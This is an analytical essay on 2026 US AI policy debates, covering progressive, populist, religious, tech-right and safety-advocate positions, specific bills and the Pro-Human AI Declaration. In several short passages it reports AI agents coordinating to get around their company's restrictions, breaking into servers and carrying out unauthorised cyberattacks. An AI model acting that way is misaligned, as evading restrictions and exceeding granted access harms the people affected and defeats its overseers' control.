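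He thinks dismissing AI as fake hurts the left politically. If AI is fake, there is nothing to do but expose the trick or wait for the bubble to burst. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, and within weeks three companies had released much stronger models. Meanwhile the right, from the investors around Trump to Steve Bannon, agrees that the technology is real, so it gets to set the terms of the debate.

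Kagan-Kans is right about capability. By December 2026 frontier models were solving complex problems on their own, writing their own internal code and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Bender claims that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. No performance could refute that claim, so legislators can't use it to predict what the next model will be able to do.

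Kagan-Kans is less convincing about the politics. He mocks the left for believing both that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work, but an employer persuaded by a sales pitch can dismiss people even if the software doesn't work. Hayes starts from this possibility in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with the technology writer Brian Merchant. In his own reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant cites the strikes, the data-centre campaigns and the majority support for state AI laws, though he admits that AI executives have done much to frighten the public themselves. Kagan-Kans exempts many politicians from his charge, especially Sanders.

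Catherine Bracy mostly sides with the critics, but for a different reason. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that it doesn't matter politically whether AI is hype, because it is already changing people's lives. She thinks the left has good policies but a poor story. Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while Bannon and Josh Hawley talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She wants progressives to connect their structural argument to those concerns, which they can't do while insisting the technology is trivial.

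Bracy is right that people can oppose automated dismissals without a theory of superintelligence, but what progressives want Congress to do first depends on how powerful they think AI is. Jon Bateman said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for lay-offs and the technology fails, the problem would probably resolve itself quite soon.

People who think AI is overhyped tend to focus first on money and electricity. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason* asks why an industry supposedly essential to prosperity is so bad at making money, and whether it deserves the electricity it demands. Whitney Curry Wimbish and David Dayen, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), would use existing laws. They suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want a slowdown because the companies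 are burning through investors' cash. Bracy's coalition and the unions prioritise rules for employers and strong state laws, since these help however capable AI turns out to be. Progressives who expect AI to escape human control want power to stop its development, so wage rules cannot be their main priority.

### How Sanders and Casar joined two causes

Sanders was the senior opposition member of the Senate committee that handles labour when he took up AI. At that stage he treated extinction as one of many concerns. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he listed AI's effects on the economy, politics, war and childhood, along with a "very real fear" that a superintelligent system could take control of the planet.

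In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combined the items in one bill. It would halt the construction and upgrading of data centres until Congress passed a law to stop companies from releasing products that threaten working families, privacy, civil rights "and the future of humanity", as quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers, the environment and humanity's survival.

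Casar came to the issue through economic concerns. Earlier in 2026, he called on Democrats to become "AI populists" and stand with people who expect AI to make a few billionaires richer and everyone else poorer and less safe (Dahlkamp and Brugger, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The break-ins followed that summer. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

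On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. By now the two causes had merged into the argument that a public agency must be able to stop both the companies and their machines, because the companies cannot control the machines and the public cannot control the companies. Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". A Jacobin cover story had already linked extinction risk to capitalism, and its author regretted in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that most of the left was not engaging.

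The two causes are linked, since a company racing its rivals for profit has a reason to skimp on precautions. Some insiders agree about the danger, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill and are quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). But breaking the companies' power would not make AI safe, because a publicly owned or Chinese laboratory could also lose control of a system. Sanders accepts the point about China and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as the model for an agreement.

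His plans also conflict with each other. In June he proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company, vote its shares to block harmful decisions, and perhaps use the profits for Medicare and education. A government that paid for health care out of AI profits would have a strong reason not to pause AI.

### Democrats who would rather negotiate

Other Democrats want a narrower law that some Republicans can vote for. The main attempt in 2026 was Lori Trahan's draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes how it quickly ran into trouble. Trahan said that the threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day", but she also did not want to smother innovation. She accepted the draft's limit on state laws to win Republican support. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions,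 opposed that limit, as did the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group.

A panel of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent but thought she had moved before building a consensus. He promised a separate framework for Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, by the end of the year. The compromise did not win over Republican leaders either. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the committee chairman, not Obernolte, for a bill.

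The split is over what kind of problem AI poses as well as how frightening it is. In September Gottheimer, who had found Trahan's draft inadequate, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with the Republican Mike Lawler. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia drafted a bill that would make large platforms admit independent AI agents and oblige those agents to protect users' data. These Democrats treat AI as a series of problems that Congress can solve one at a time. Sanders and Casar think the problem is the companies' power, so in their view a bill the companies accept probably fails to address it.

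The two camps also use legislation differently. Trahan wrote a draft to attract votes in the current Congress. Progressives regard the superintelligence ban as a priority for presidential candidates as well as for Congress, according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026). The ban can therefore be useful to them even if it doesn't pass. Casar also suspects that money makes his colleagues timid. He says consultants advise candidates to avoid the subject so that AI-funded groups won't spend millions against them, and in the autumn he urged all Democrats to refuse such money, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). But a Democrat can also want a narrow bill because broad ones don't get Republican votes.

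Casar will lead the Progressive Caucus again in the new Congress. The caucus has more than 100 members, and he will meet Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, every week, as Birenbaum reported in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (2026). If those members voted together, they could defeat any AI bill that Republicans also opposed, but they could not pass a bill by themselves.

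### Which safety measures progressives resist

Progressives sometimes oppose measures meant to make AI safer. Like decentralists, they fear that licensing and common standards will protect the biggest companies. In September Dario Amodei suggested letting the leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization". The EFF, a digital civil liberties group, similarly warns that powerful companies and officials want Congress to act partly because AI could redistribute power in ways they can't control.

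Sanders and Casar would require developers of advanced systems to get federal approval before deployment, which is effectively a licence. So they object to letting companies write and run the tests, but not to testing itself. Their design would remove the industry's control over the standards, though a small developer might still struggle to afford the process.

Surveillance raises a similar question of design. Progressives who want to stop employers and sellers from exploiting personal data are unlikely to welcome a security agency collecting the same data in the name of safety. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor companies' frontier systems throughout their development. Congress could require this without making developers hand over users' conversations, which would extend the monitoring to the public. Progressives might also trust a technical regulator with powers they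 would refuse to the Department of Homeland Security.

Labour and civil liberties groups object most strongly to federal deals that cancel state protections. An article on the New York State Senate's website argues that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws has in practice been almost no law, rather than the single federal law usually presented as the other choice. Lawfare made the same case against an earlier proposal for a ten-year moratorium, which would have stopped states from acting against discriminatory lending, unsafe vehicles or intrusive workplace monitoring even though no federal standard existed.

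That argument fits the moratorium better than it fits Trahan's draft. Most of Lawfare's examples concern how people use AI, which her draft would have left to the states. Companies could still have disputed in court which state laws counted as rules on development. Unions and civil rights groups might well accept a federal minimum that states could add to, so the argument is again an objection to a particular bargain.

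AI Now complains that talk of extinction has distracted from present harms and produced mostly voluntary schemes written with the industry, but it defended SB 1047, a binding rule on the most advanced models. Wimbish and Dayen are among the sceptics who reject safety law as such. They call the alarm of September 2026 "mass panic" and would rely on existing laws. Sanders and Casar say that the summer's break-ins violated existing law, which did not prevent them. Wimbish and Dayen could answer that laws deter companies only when officials enforce them.

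## The divided right

The Republican coalition includes the most powerful opponents of AI regulation and some of its strongest supporters. Populists, religious conservatives, the tech right and security conservatives each have their own reasons, and many politicians share the views of more than one group.

### Workers and the states

Populists believe large technology firms are taking power from ordinary people, as they believe earlier elites did through trade deals and immigration. According to Curi, Steve Bannon told the Washington summit in September that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". A year earlier, Josh Hawley argued at the National Conservatism conference that the AI industry was enriching a small elite at the expense of working people's jobs and liberty.

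In February, Hawley introduced the GRID Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would require data centres to have their own power supply so that households do not pay for it (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, he opened an investigation and asked experts at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". After Republicans lost heavily in November, even in safe states, he urged his colleagues to legislate in their last six weeks in the majority and called for a moratorium on data centres.

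Populists also defend the right of states to regulate AI. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, argued in November 2025 that taking this power away would subsidise large technology companies and leave states unable to deal with online censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centres' demands on power and water. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws on states' rights grounds, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Populists also have a practical reason to defend state power, since a Republican governor can pass a law that the White House would never propose.

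### Dignity and children

Religious conservatives believe that a person's worth comes from God and does not depend on what the person can do. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took this view in a 2023 resolution asking that human dignity be central to any rules on AI. Many religious conservatives also reject transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits through technology, because they think it treats human nature as a defect.

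Many religious parents worry most about harms that AI could cause without escaping control. A chatbot that obeyed its developer perfectly could still replace a child's friends or draw a teenager into a sexual conversation. Safety advocates might regard such a chatbot as a minor problem.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his chief adviser on it represented the technology industry. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Hawley and Blumenthal have taken up the child-safety cause. In October 2026 they asked Google to explain how it markets AI to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026).

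### The race with China and the fear of censorship

The tech right argues that if rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, the world will end up using Chinese systems and the delay will not make it any safer. David Sacks also warned in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession.

Its other main argument concerns speech. An agency that can approve or reject a model can also pressure the developer to change the model's answers. Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden officials had told him that they expected two or three large companies to run AI under close government control, and that he should not bother funding start-ups. JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that American AI must not become a tool for censorship. The fear is reasonable, though Trump's own policy poses the same danger. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy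 only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, which gives companies a commercial reason to adjust their models' answers.

Sacks goes further and blames the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Basu recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). In September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation timed for the election. But who funds a warning has little bearing on whether it is true, and much of the recent alarm followed AI companies' own disclosures about what their models had done.

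### Chips and dangerous capabilities

Security conservatives are comfortable with state power when it is used against a foreign rival. They see advanced AI as a military technology, so they want to keep the best chips away from China, protect American laboratories from spies, and know early if a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The tech right also wants to beat China but would sell chips freely, which security conservatives think will help the buyers catch up.

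Security conservatives can work with Democrats. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren. The act would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling their best processors to China. These conservatives are less likely to support rules on domestic harms, and they would probably resist any rule that delayed American laboratories without delaying Chinese ones.

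### Donors and issues that voters notice

The tech right has fewer voters behind it than the populists or the religious right, but much more money. In *The devil you know*, Anton Leicht, an analyst of AI politics, argues that donors tend to win on quiet issues and lose on issues that voters notice. A politician who helps a donor on an obscure question gains money and loses no votes. Once voters care about the question, the same favour can lose more votes than the money can win back. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters when they choose.

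Weigel's comparison of two super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit, fits the idea. The cryptocurrency industry's fund succeeded in 2024 while defending a product few Americans owned, but the AI industry's fund ran into widespread anger.

Chip controls offer a good test because they went from obscure to prominent within a year. In December 2025 congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. That month Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Few voters followed either decision. In the autumn of 2026 an alleged espionage scandal hit Nvidia and Jensen Huang, who is no longer its chief executive. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes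 Huang's role in the White House's approach to China as outsized. The scandal emboldened China hawks in Congress, and the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require American licences for advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the computing power from abroad.

Leicht's claim predicts this reversal, but the scandal also gave officials new reasons to worry about smuggling. They might have tightened the rule even if no voter had heard of the scandal.

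Data centres were among the most visible AI issues of the election year. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres while Trump kept up his support. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire", but Congress has not halted construction anywhere. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed only that technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centres need. Public attention has led the industry to lose some local projects and may yet cost it money, but it has not stopped construction.

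The industry also got some of what it wanted on state laws after a very public defeat. In December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump signed an executive order that told officials to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier note in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. Leicht could reply that voters can hold an opinion without voting on it. That is true, but somebody then has to measure salience separately, because otherwise anyone could call an issue quiet after donors win it.

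September 2026 is the hardest case for him. Fear of AI was widespread in the news, but the president joined his friends in Silicon Valley in rejecting it, and Congress passed no safety law. Even wealthy tech leaders were divided, since Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all asking for restraint while Sacks and his fellow investors dismissed the alarm.

Leicht's claim therefore seems to hold better for votes than for outcomes. Few Republicans will vote for what the industry wants once people are watching. But opponents of a safety law don't need to win a vote if a committee chairman or the president is on their side, and voter anger has to be strong enough to overcome both.

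### What Trump said

Trump's statements in the autumn look at first like a gradual softening. The order in which he made them suggests otherwise.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins".

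The next day Trump posted that he was "the Hoax Buster" and called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu notes that Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, and said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

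Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI in general. He announced it on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, which suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The task force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), though being consulted gives religious groups less power than a vote would.

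In an interview CBS broadcast on 8 November, days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed willing to work with Democrats on them. He objected to rules that would let China pull far ahead and claimed that China had none, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was wrong about China, which since 2023 has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, although many of its rules concern political content.

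Eleven days later he spoke to foreign leaders at a summit in Shenzhen. Bloomberg quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News as *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), quoted him as opposing "globalist regulation".

The word matters because "robust" would cover a strict law passed by Congress, while "globalist" would refer to treaties and international bodies and leave domestic bills open. The audience makes AFP's version plausible, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. But in both versions he also rejected "anything to control and stifle" AI, which could describe almost any bill he disliked. The speech is weak evidence of a new hard line on domestic bills.

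Trump's November interview was more a return to an earlier answer than a change of mind, since he had allowed for guardrails the day before he called the fears a hoax. He did not say in any of these remarks whether he would sign a bill on disclosure, outside testing or a duty of care. His clearest signal was about data centres' power costs. Newsweek reports that he said he would have signed Husted's bill on those costs, which failed in the Senate.

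His worry about losing to China is more consistent than his view of the danger, and so is his willingness to use powers he controls himself, as with the task force and the chip rule. He would almost certainly see a ban on superintelligence as a way of losing to China. He would be more likely to support a testing law if his own officials ran the tests instead of an independent agency, especially if he could present it as part of winning the race. This is a guess about his preferences, and he has changed his tone within a day before.

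### Where the right can join the left

Conservatives who want rules can find partners on the left for most measures, though seldom the same partners twice.

| Measure | Conservatives who could join | Likely partners on the left | What could break the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting children from chatbots | Religious conservatives, populists | Most Democrats | Broad rules on what a chatbot may say |
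| Making data centres pay for power | Populists, possibly Trump | Progressives, moderate Democrats | A national halt to construction |
| Keeping state AI laws | Populists, religious conservatives | Progressives, unions | State laws on discrimination by algorithms |
| Chip export controls | Security conservatives, populists | Warren and other China critics | Linking the controls to a deal with China |
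| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Security conservatives, populists | Safety-minded Democrats | Disagreement over who runs the tests |
| Reporting AI lay-offs | Some populists | Unions, progressives | New rights for unions |

Left-right partnerships can shrink quickly, as the debate over data centres shows. Hawley and Bernie Sanders both want a national moratorium on building them, but Marshall supports local ones, and Blumenthal has not publicly endorsed a national one either. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is different from one prepared to halt construction across the country. Democrats need four Republican senators, and Hawley may be the only one they can count on to support a national halt.

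International agreements divide the two camps most directly. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, which leaves no room for the treaty that Sanders seeks. This complicates a ban on superintelligence, which both men support in some form. Security conservatives will object to a ban that binds only American companies, since China could carry on. Nationalists will object to a ban that depends on a treaty, because it would mean trusting China and letting an international body inspect American laboratories. Rules on testing or child safety avoid the problem, since Congress can justify them whatever China does.

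Content moderation, deciding what people may post or what a chatbot may say, is harder to avoid. Many conservatives believe that social media companies suppressed their views, and suspect that rules against misinformation or bias would do the same in AI. In his order against state laws, Trump complained that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Many progressives see that law as protection from unfair decisions about jobs and loans. A child-safety bill can probably keep the support of both groups if it bans specific conduct, such as sexual conversations with minors. A bill that requires companies to prevent "harmful" content leaves an official to decide what is harmful, and each side will fear that the official will come from the other side.

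Immigration divides the coalition less when a bill covers private companies than when it covers government. Bannon has long attacked H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, and he fought publicly with Musk over them in late 2024. Sanders has also criticised the visas as a source of cheap labour. But in 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE agreed to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, about $30 million for software to help it track and deport migrants. Progressives who want limits on government surveillance would probably want to restrict such systems, while most populists want more deportations. An AI bill that covers immigration agencies is therefore likely to lose the support of one group or the other.

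Populists and unions agree that AI threatens workers, but they disagree about how workers should defend themselves. In November 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed making large companies report lay-offs caused by AI to the Labor Department. A reporting rule gives unions no new power, so a conservative can support it fairly easily. Unions also want to bargain over how employers use the technology, and many Republicans who speak for workers oppose that. DeSantis signed a law in 2023 that stopped most of Florida's public-sector unions, including teachers' unions, from collecting dues through payroll deductions. Hawley is more sympathetic to unions and has sponsored a bill to speed up first contracts for newly formed ones, but few Republicans have joined him.

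## Safety advocates and their choice of allies

Safety advocates have expertise and rich donors but few voters of their own, so they need partners to pass a law. Some want to ally with unions, parents and populists, while others would rather make a deal with the AI industry.

### Why they want binding rules

Governments usually improve safety rules after accidents. Safety advocates think some AI accidents would be too large to learn from, because nobody can compensate the dead or recall a system that has escaped human control. They also doubt that companies, even cautious ones, can hold back voluntarily, because a developer that spends months on testing may lose customers and investors to rivals that don't. A law that binds all the large developers would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

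The companies also know far more about their models than anyone else does. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which meets California's disclosure requirement with a short, general account of how it manages risk. In June 2026 a vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable 5 model apparently surprised the federal government. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the department was right, but he thinks Congress should give officials powers designed for such cases. He would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law.

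Disclosure rules reduce this secrecy, but a company can publish an honest account of a dangerous model and release it anyway. Many safety advocates therefore also want independent testing, and some want a power to block releases.

### The case for a broad alliance

In March 2026 a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates should join the many more people who are angry about jobs, children, surveillance and cyberattacks.

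The argument assumes that politicians follow voters and that few voters will mobilise over extinction, which came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation. It also assumes that safety advocates cannot outspend the industry. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs, claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks safety advocates can match that power only by joining constituencies that are already powerful. He calls the fears about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of one disease, unaccountable billionaires. John Sherman, a campaigner who cares most about extinction, thinks advocates have to "take side roads" to reach that issue.

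People who blame the same billionaires may still want largely unrelated laws. Cyberattacks are probably the best link between voters and safety advocates, since both recognise the danger of a model that can break into a bank's systems, and examiners can test for it. Surveillance and lay-offs depend mostly on what governments and employers do with existing models, and Congress could regulate both without anyone testing a new one.

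Some campaigners are already trying to pressure politicians this way. Guardrails Action warned candidates in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). But the anger may be hard to organise. In experiments reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, political messages about AI changed which policies people wanted but made them less willing to campaign.

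The analyst Anton Leicht expects coalition partners to redirect the AI safety cause. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he published in September 2025, argues that a movement needs a stable demand to hold together, but useful safety rules change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already be making an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. Supporters of AI safety can't see the risk of extinction fall, so they may drift towards issues where they can see results.

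Leicht also fears that people would blame every safety group for a movement's worst moments. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. Transformer replies that climate campaigning grew for decades without provoking the violence one might have expected, and that organising gives angry people a better outlet.

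The climate movement had a message for everyone, but many Republicans came to see it as a left-wing cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* blames this partly on the industries that carbon rules threatened and partly on campaigners who also took up other progressive causes. It advises AI safety advocates to stay silent on unrelated issues and court both parties. One reader objected that the left was the natural ally because the right cared only about industry and war. The author replied with two Republican counterexamples, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

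### The case for a narrow bargain

In autumn 2025, Leicht proposed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety advocates make a deal with the tech right, their main opponents. Congress would pass federal rules on frontier models, with at least light testing before release or some oversight of the companies that build them. In return it would override a wider range of state AI laws. Safety advocates would have to keep jobs, children and other causes out of the bill.

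One argument is that as AI enters daily life, voters will care more about jobs and children, and politicians can respond with laws that do nothing about frontier models. Unions and child-safety groups readily joined safety advocates against the moratorium on state laws because it threatened rules that each group wanted, but they have no similar reason to fight for model testing. If a popular child-safety bill included a testing clause, the industry could not defeat the whole bill, so it would lobby against that clause, which few voters would miss, and the partners would give it up to save the rest. The tech right is also losing influence as the public turns against AI, so it should want a deal while it still has something to offer.

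Events have weakened one of these premises. Leicht saw "no obvious mechanisms" that would make voters care more about frontier safety itself, and doubted that warning shots would be enough. The break-ins of summer 2026 were warning shots, and by September senators, AI executives and the president were arguing about the danger. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, who saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. Leicht can still point out that Congress has passed no such law.

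Distrust is another obstacle. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalls that most people he spoke to at The Curve, a frontier AI conference in Berkeley, would have taken a deal if they could, but each camp suspected the other of wanting to cheat. The tactics he suggests might make this worse. He writes that groups with commitments to other partners could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while privately telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. A union that found out would have good reason not to work with those groups again.

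Bullock objects to broad preemption of state laws because it could lock in the standards of 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass safety laws, and they will probably pass stronger ones as the risks grow. He would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reporting that displaced state rules only on those subjects. He thinks most safety advocates and some of the bill's other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would then support it or stay neutral. This looks like the most workable version of the bargain, though it gives the industry less than it wants.

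In June 2026 the main safety groups rejected the Great American AI Act because of its limits on state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of which ended with images of a vigil for dead children. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that the campaign ignored the draft's safety rules and that the movement had relied entirely on one alliance. He acknowledges the argument that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. He replies that nobody knows which strategy will work, so donors should fund many groups with different politics, including some that can talk to Republicans about national security. One drawback is that a politician could then pick the group with the weakest demands and still claim the support of safety advocates.

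A few campaigners think both camps worry too much about tactics. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction and advocates should tell them about it plainly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at his organisation, ControlAI, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back safety measures in public. The essay still treats extinction as the wrong message for the general public. Public backing also carries much less political risk for a legislator than a vote on a bill with penalties.

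### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broad alliance had its first big meeting in January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included staff from Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the ACLU, the AFL-CIO and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

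The coalition wrote its declaration over several workshops and published it on 4 March, according to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, concentration of power, the human experience (which covers family and childhood), personal liberty, and corporate accountability. The news agency AFP reported 34 principles, probably because a version from the January meeting listed one twice. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed.

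Some of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* are very demanding. They include a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. But by the declaration's own wording, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO's technology institute added a separate statement that supports this spirit and asks for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, neither of which is among the principles.

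The text leaves out most of the choices that divide the signatories. It does not address preemption, open-weight models or chip exports, and it does not specify a regulator or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus on superintelligence. Bannon and a progressive can both support the ban even if he expects Trump to enforce it and the progressive expects a new independent agency to do so.

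### From a principle to a clause

One of the principles would put AI development under "independent safety standards and rigorous oversight", which almost anyone in the alliance can agree to. But a statute has to specify which companies must comply, which harms count, who checks compliance, and what happens to companies that fail. The House draft of June 2026 specified most of this, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out its terms.

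The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to assess and manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. That threshold suits safety advocates. But an audit based on it would miss a child harmed by a chatbot or a worker unfairly fired by software, and many religious conservatives and unions joined the alliance because of such cases.

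"Independent" also needs a definition. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the company pays its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The federal draft would require audits twice a year and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, license the auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock still sees a gap, because the draft would punish a company for failing to hire an auditor but not clearly for ignoring the auditor's findings. NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the draft's audit regime "aggressive".

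The draft's three-year limit on state laws would have covered those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. By similar reasoning, Texas would almost certainly lose its ban on developing AI that poses as a child while describing sexual conduct. Idaho might lose its chatbot safety law, because companies may have to change how they train their models to comply.

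Public Citizen had signed the declaration in March. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), its technology counsel called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, Roll Call reported. Both groups objected to the states' loss of authority. Yet Public Citizen also signed the September letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory audits. The coalition can therefore agree on an audit clause, but perhaps not on one that enough Republicans would vote for.

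### What would favour each strategy

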